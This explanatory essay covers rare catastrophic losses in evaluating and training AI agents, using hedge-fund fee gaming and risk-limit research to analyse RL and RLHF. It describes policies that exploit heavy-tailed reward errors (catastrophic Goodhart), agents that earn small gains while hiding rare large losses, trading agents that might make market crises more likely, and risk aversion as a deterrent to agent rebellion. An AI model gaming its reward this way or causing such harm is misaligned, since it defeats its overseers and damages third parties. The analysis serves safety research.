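Suppose a deployer compares two versions of a purchasing agent. The risky version earns $1 more per episode than the safe one, but once in 10,000 episodes it loses $50,000. Those losses average $5 per episode, so the risky version is $4 worse per episode on average. But a trial of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of including no such loss, in which case the risky version finishes $1,000 ahead.

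A longer trial helps, because one loss outweighs the extra earnings from almost 50,000 episodes. The deployer needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a loss and ranking the versions correctly.

Testing more versions can make the choice worse. If the deployer tests one safe version and three risky ones for 1,000 episodes each, a risky version wins unless all three suffer a loss during testing. The deployer therefore chooses the wrong one 99.9% of the time.

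Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a policy toward the actions that earned more reward, has a milder form of this problem. With batches of 1,000 episodes, 90% of batches push the agent toward the risky policy. The rest push it away, about 49 times as hard if they contain one loss, so a long enough training run moves the agent away from the risky policy on average. But developers often limit the size of each update to keep training stable. If that limit makes all updates the same size, training moves the agent toward the risky policy, because nine in ten updates favor it.

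### Fund managers who imitate skill

People who are paid for results can exploit this weakness on purpose. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a manager called Oz who has no investment skill and raises $100 million:

1. Oz sells 111 options. Each pays its buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability occurs within the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. The price of each option is its expected cost, $100,000.
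2. He puts the investors' money and the proceeds, $111 million in all, into Treasury bills that yield 4%, so he can always pay the buyers.
3. There is a 90% chance that the options expire worthless and the fund earns 15.5%. Otherwise the buyers receive $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. He can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years, and there is a 59% chance that the fund never crashes in that time.

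Foster and Young prove a general version. Suppose a skilled manager beats a benchmark by the factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T over T years. A manager without skill can produce the same record with probability 1/(x₁x₂…x_T) by selling options so that, in each year t, the fund beats the benchmark by the factor x_t with probability 1/x_t and otherwise falls to zero. Foster and Young assume that the manager can sell these options at their expected cost, and that the benchmark is either safe or has continuously distributed returns. If fees are never negative, the unskilled manager's expected fees are at least as large a fraction of the fund's expected gross return as the skilled manager's.

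The table shows how likely the imitation is to survive.

| Excess return imitated | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Foster and Young note that, under the usual fees, even a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes he is skilled does best by exposing investors to rare large losses.

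The first of three possible remedies is deferred pay. Suppose a benchmark doubles over ten years, and the manager is paid only at the end, receiving 20% of the fund's gains above it. A manager who imitates a 3% annual excess return still has a 74% chance of earning a fee worth 13.8% of the fund's initial value.

The second is to make managers invest their own money. This deters a risk-neutral manager very little, because selling options at a fair price doesn't change the expected value of the manager's stake. Managers may also be able to offset the stake with trades elsewhere.

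The third is a penalty for poor results, secured by a deposit d. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by a total factor of x. She could gain d(x − 1) by investing the deposit herself, so she accepts the contract only if the fee is larger than that. An unskilled manager earns the fee with probability 1/x and otherwise loses the deposit, so he accepts if fee/x is larger than d(1 − 1/x). Multiplying both sides by x gives fee > d(x − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. A penalty that keeps out every unskilled, risk-neutral manager therefore keeps out the skilled ones too.

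The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), extends the analysis to clawback, which makes managers return past bonuses after a loss. According to the abstract, neither deferral nor clawback stops the imitation unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts. In their model, investors infer a manager's skill from past returns and move their money accordingly, while the manager can secretly make trades with any distribution of payoffs but no expected excess return. In a simplified version, the manager's best disguise is to sell disaster insurance and add noise to the premiums so investors can't recognize the trade. The temptation to do this is greatest when managers are impatient, when their strategies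 work with large sums, and when skill earns a high return per unit of risk.

Makarov and Plantin's solution relies on gambling fooling investors only for a while. Their contract changes the dates of payment according to the manager's cumulative results and always promises at least as much as the manager could earn elsewhere, which removes the incentive to gamble. This does not contradict Foster and Young, who ask for a contract that attracts only skilled managers, whereas Makarov and Plantin ask how to stop a manager of unknown skill from gambling. Makarov and Plantin can also wait until the manager's skill becomes clear, but that wait may be too long for losses that occur once in a century.

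### Why limits on tail risk can fail

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proves that, under some conditions, limiting expected shortfall has no effect on such behavior, even though it seems a natural way to restrain it.

A theorem on expected-shortfall limits assumes that a trader is risk-seeking in the left tail, meaning that the trader's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss. Formally, the utility u(x) of a large loss stays above −c|x|^η for some c > 0 and some η between 0 and 1. A trader who can at worst be fired fits this description, as does a company with limited liability. The theorem also assumes that the market is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any payoff, and that the price of a payoff in the worst states, relative to its probability, has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the trader can get as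 close to the maximum possible utility with an expected-shortfall limit as without one. The same holds for a value-at-risk limit.

Suppose a trader wants to gain $1 million almost always, but the average of the worst 1% of outcomes must not fall below −$1 million. The trader could accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $19 million or a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing about $2 billion, and gain $1 million otherwise. Both options have an expected shortfall of $1 million, so both meet the limit. But if the trader's dislike of a loss grows with its square root, the second loss counts for only about a tenth as much as the first after weighting by probability, so the trader prefers the larger, rarer loss.

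The full theorem requires unbounded losses, which makes it less relevant in practice. In the standard Black-Scholes model of share prices, with a zero interest rate and an expected return of half a standard deviation over the year, a trader who starts with nothing could almost always gain $100,000 by accepting about a 1-in-300,000 chance of losing $3.2 billion. To gain $1 million this way under the same limit, the trader would have to risk losing more than 10^19 dollars, and no one would believe a promise to pay that much. A hard cap on losses therefore restores much of the limit's effect.

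Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the expected value of a penalty that grows faster than the loss, such as the square of the loss. With a squared penalty, the $2 billion loss counts about 110 times as much as the $19 million loss after weighting each by its probability. However, the expected squared loss is infinite for any Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less. Without a cap, the limit would therefore forbid every activity with such losses, however small its typical loss.

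Checking more often can also help. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, study limits that apply throughout the trading period instead of only to the final result. A limit that is strict enough relative to the asset's expected return per unit of risk caps the trader's position. But they argue that an expected-shortfall limit still fails if the trader can use derivatives, because the trader can keep renewing short-lived bets on rare events. The choice of permitted trades therefore matters as much as the frequency of checks.

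### Which remedies carry over to AI agents

A developer can delay an AI agent's reward for an action until the consequences are known, much as a firm can defer an employee's bonus. For example, the developer could score a contract after it ends. This delay makes training slower and makes it harder to determine which of many earlier actions caused the result. A simulation can shorten the wait if it includes the delayed losses.

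When a loss surfaces, the developer can apply the equivalent of a clawback by lowering the reward for the episodes that led to it and retraining the model. This changes future behavior but recovers no money. It also can't deter an agent in advance unless training has already included such corrections.

Requiring people to put their own money at stake has no direct counterpart for AI agents, because an agent does not bear a loss the way a person does. The provider can post collateral, as under the Agentic Risk Standard. This gives the provider a reason to train the agent well, but it affects the agent only through that training.

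Transparency, which Foster and Young consider necessary, is the remedy that carries over best to AI agents. Investors may never learn what a hedge fund holds, but a deployer can log an agent's actions and test copies of it in invented situations. These checks could reveal, long before the first $50,000 loss, that an agent earns its extra dollar by, say, skipping backups.

### Training on the worst outcomes

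A developer can replace the average reward with the average of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1% of episodes, the safe version in the earlier example averages $0 and the risky one about −$499, compared with the risky version's average of −$4 over all episodes. This makes the difference obvious once a loss has occurred. But in the 90% of trials without a loss, the risky version still ranks first, because even its worst 1% of episodes each earned an extra dollar.

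The usual training method also wastes data because it uses only the worst episodes to estimate how to change the policy. At the 1% level, a batch of 1,000 episodes provides ten useful ones. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) identifies a second problem. The training signal can vanish when all the worst episodes have the same result, because nothing then distinguishes better actions from worse ones.

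*Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every episode but capping high returns. If the cap equals the best policy's value at risk (the return at the edge of its worst cases), maximizing the average capped return leads to the same policy as maximizing the average of the worst cases. In the purchasing example, the right cap is the safe version's own return. The risky version's extra dollar then doesn't count, so the risky version scores the same as the safe one in 90% of trials and lower in the other 10%. But the developer does not know the best policy's value at risk in advance and has to estimate it during training.

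Another approach is to extrapolate from moderate losses to extreme ones. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) do this with the peaks-over-threshold method and train a neural network to reduce the expected shortfall estimated from the fitted tail. When a statistical test rejects the fit at every threshold, they use the ordinary average of the worst losses instead. An earlier version by Davar and colleagues recalculated the objective once for every parameter in the policy, which is impractical for a large network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin obtain the adjustments for all the parameters from a single calculation.

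They tested the method on hedging, where an agent trades to offset the risk of a financial contract, using 50,000 to 400,000 simulated market paths to train the agents. Under normal conditions, the new agents behaved much like agents trained on the ordinary average of the worst losses, but they lost less in extreme scenarios at every training set size.

This is encouraging for market risk, but the estimator cannot represent the heaviest tails in this subject. It calculates the shape parameter as ξ = 1/2 − m²/(2v), where m and v are the mean and variance of the excesses over the threshold. ξ is therefore always below 1/2, which corresponds to a tail index α above 2. That suits share prices, which have an α of about 3, but banks' operational losses appear to have heavier tails, which the method would understate. It also wouldn't help with the purchasing agent, which has no moderate losses to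 extrapolate from.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model to follow different levels of caution, each defined by a share of worst outcomes. This model did slightly worse than specialist models trained separately for each level. In most cases, specialists trained with the new method beat those trained with an earlier risk-averse method. A deployer could in principle use the single model cautiously for payments and less cautiously for drafting e-mails, without training it twice.

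### Making rare losses visible

If rare losses are missing from the data, a developer can simulate more of them. Suppose the $50,000 loss happens once in 100 simulated episodes instead of once in 10,000, and the developer counts each loss at a hundredth of its size to compensate. A trial of 1,000 episodes then contains about ten losses, and the estimated disadvantage of the risky version is $4, give or take $1.60. Fewer than one in 300 such trials fail to rank the safe version first, compared with nine in ten at the original loss frequency.

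*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies a related idea to text. Its method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward outputs that the main model rarely produces, then trains the main model to avoid them.

Both methods require knowing what can go wrong or being able to find it. A simulator contains only the disasters its designers thought of, and a search for bad outputs needs a reward that detects them. Financial crises are a hard case. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) concludes that AI will not learn much about crises from past data. He puts their frequency at one in 43 years and notes that there are no data on how large trades affect liquidity, the ease of buying and selling.

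Developers can penalize irreversible actions without data on losses. If the risky purchasing agent earns its extra dollar in every episode by deleting records without a backup, a $2 penalty per deletion makes it rank last in every trial. But the developer must choose the penalty in advance, perhaps with irreversibility scores like those of Xu and colleagues. The agent may refuse deletions that the task requires if the penalty is too high, and training may favor harmful actions that are missing from the list of irreversible ones.

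### Clipped rewards

Developers sometimes clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Researchers working on Atari games, for example, commonly clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. This stabilizes training, but it can understate the losses that matter most.

If the purchasing agent's developer clips losses at $100, the risky version's rare loss averages only one cent per episode. That version then looks 99 cents better per episode instead of $4 worse, and more data would not correct the error. Any clip below about $10,000 reverses the ranking. Clipping effectively gives the agent limited liability, because a loss of $50,000 counts no more than one of $100. Armstrong and Brigo show that this kind of utility is dangerous.

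*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the same point about a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its rewards were bounded. The paper adds that clipping can be harmless when the reward is not the true goal, as with game scores. For an agent that handles money, a developer who needs bounded rewards could instead cap only the gains, as *Return Capping* does, or restrict the agent's permissions so that real losses stay within the reward's range.

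### When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed

So far we have assumed that the reward is accurate but the worst outcomes are too rare to observe. A different problem arises when the reward is occasionally far too high. For example, an accounting fault might credit a trading agent with a billion dollars it never earned, and training would then reinforce whatever actions triggered the fault.

Kwa and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they also penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q(x) is the original probability of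 an answer x and P(x) is the new one.

The measured reward U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the original policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average measured reward above M and a KL divergence from the original policy below ε. If V is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from X, the true value under such policies approaches a level no higher than the original one. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

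Suppose the original rewards follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, a minimum of 1 and a mean of 2. A policy can raise the mean to about 12 by producing rewards above 1,000 in 0.5% of cases and otherwise behaving as before, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.04. Producing rewards above a million in 0.0005% of cases raises the mean by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.00007. If the original rewards were exponentially distributed, raising the mean from 2 to 12 would require a KL divergence of at least 3.2. A KL penalty therefore hardly restrains the policy when rewards are heavy-tailed, although it does when they are light-tailed.

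The theorem for policies assumes that each action leads to a known next state and that the reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions hold when a language model writes an answer, but not in a market, where other traders also affect the outcome. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce a different policy.

Light-tailed errors are less of a problem. If the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the score U has a continuous distribution, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without bound. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings no improvement in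 true value. The principle of the single big jump applies here too, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha:

- They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model. The Pythia rewards looked roughly normal, while the Starling rewards were ambiguous.
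- They scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. These rewards also looked roughly normal.
- They searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

They conclude that these reward models are consistent with light-tailed errors. But samples of this size provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 10,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Both models are also small and old by 2026 standards. They score text, whereas a reward based on money may be heavy-tailed even when it is accurate.

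Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either, because errors are seldom independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which heavy training on a reward model eventually made the true results worse. They attribute this to dependence between error and value, and infer that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the penalty with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more severely. If the measured reward has a sub-Weibull tail, any fixed limit on this divergence also limits how large the measured reward can grow. In the Pareto example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays near 3.3 whether the policy seeks rewards above a thousand or above a million, so the policy can no longer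 reduce the penalty by making the error rarer and larger.

The sub-Weibull condition excludes both the lognormal and the Pareto, the two distributions that best describe many financial losses. Hölder's inequality gives a bound for Pareto rewards whose tail index exceeds a/(a − 1), where a is the order of the divergence. The order must therefore be above 3 for a tail index of 1.5 and above 11 for a tail index of 1.1, and the higher order would restrict the policy much more.

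*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to underestimate answers when it might be wrong. Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse with an ordinary reward model but better with the pessimistic one. Pessimistic training reduces false gains, but it does not reveal real losses that are missing from the data.

### Whether a large deployer should want risk-neutral agents

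A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its expected payoff. Arguably, a large company should want exactly this, because it can absorb individual losses, and agents that turn down profitable risks cost it money every day.

Experiments with risk-averse models show how large that cost can be. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to value an amount of x dollars at −e^(−0.01x). An agent with this utility function would accept a certain $38 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. One of their test questions offers a choice between two gambles that could each lose the agent $70,000. The first has a 14% chance of that loss and an expected gain of about $14,000, while the second has a 22% chance of the loss and an expected gain of about $679,000. Under this utility function, the correct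 answer is the first gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues are concerned with agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rather than with protecting a deployer's money. They build on Thornley and MacAskill's argument that if such an agent is risk-averse about its own resources, a modest, certain payment could persuade it to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion.

The model learned to answer open-ended questions about risky decisions, drawn from a set of 960, as a copy of itself did with a written description of a risk-averse character in its prompt. It never saw the test's multiple-choice format during training. On altered versions of the test, such as ones that required a tool call, the best of twelve descriptions led to the intended choice 90% of the time for one Qwen model and 95% for the other. Models trained on the original format made that choice 46% to 57% of the time.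 Choosing the best of twelve makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, and on the two Gemma models the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards.

The same utility function would be unsuitable for a company's money. It makes the 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 as bad as a certain loss of about $49,000. If a heavy-tailed loss is uncapped, the penalty grows exponentially while the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The expected utility is then minus infinity, so the agent would refuse every such action, however profitable.

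The objection therefore holds for small, independent risks. Suppose a company with $1 billion judges outcomes by the logarithm of its wealth, a common model of moderate risk aversion. It would pay about $1 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10,000, as would a risk-neutral company. To avoid the same chance of losing $900 million, it would pay about $230,000, although the expected loss is only $90,000.

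Agents that share a model can turn small risks into large ones. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $90,000, the company can be risk-neutral as long as they fail independently. If a common fault makes them all fail at once, the company loses $900 million. An agent that considers only its own action faces the same 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $90,000 in both cases, so no attitude to risk built into individual agents can handle both correctly. The deployer has to limit the combined risk, and can then let agents be nearly risk-neutral within that limit.

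Risk neutrality also does not justify choosing the risky purchasing agent, because that agent loses $4 per episode on average. A risk-neutral deployer has as much reason as a cautious one to use longer trials or simulated losses.

### Trading agents that profit from a crisis

Making an agent more averse to its deployer's losses can be harmful if the agent profits from other people's losses. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that advanced trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". The committee says this could happen without the human manager's intention or awareness.

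The warning is hypothetical. When the committee published it in April 2025, autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be in widespread use. Rules against market manipulation already apply, and the committee notes that AI could also make markets more resilient by improving risk management.

Still, neither expected-shortfall training nor a better estimate of the firm's rare losses would prevent such behavior. A position that pays out in a crash improves a firm's worst outcomes, so training on those outcomes rewards an agent for holding it. If the agent's own trades can also make a crash more likely, its reward has to penalize harm to others, or its permissions have to keep its trades too small to move the market.
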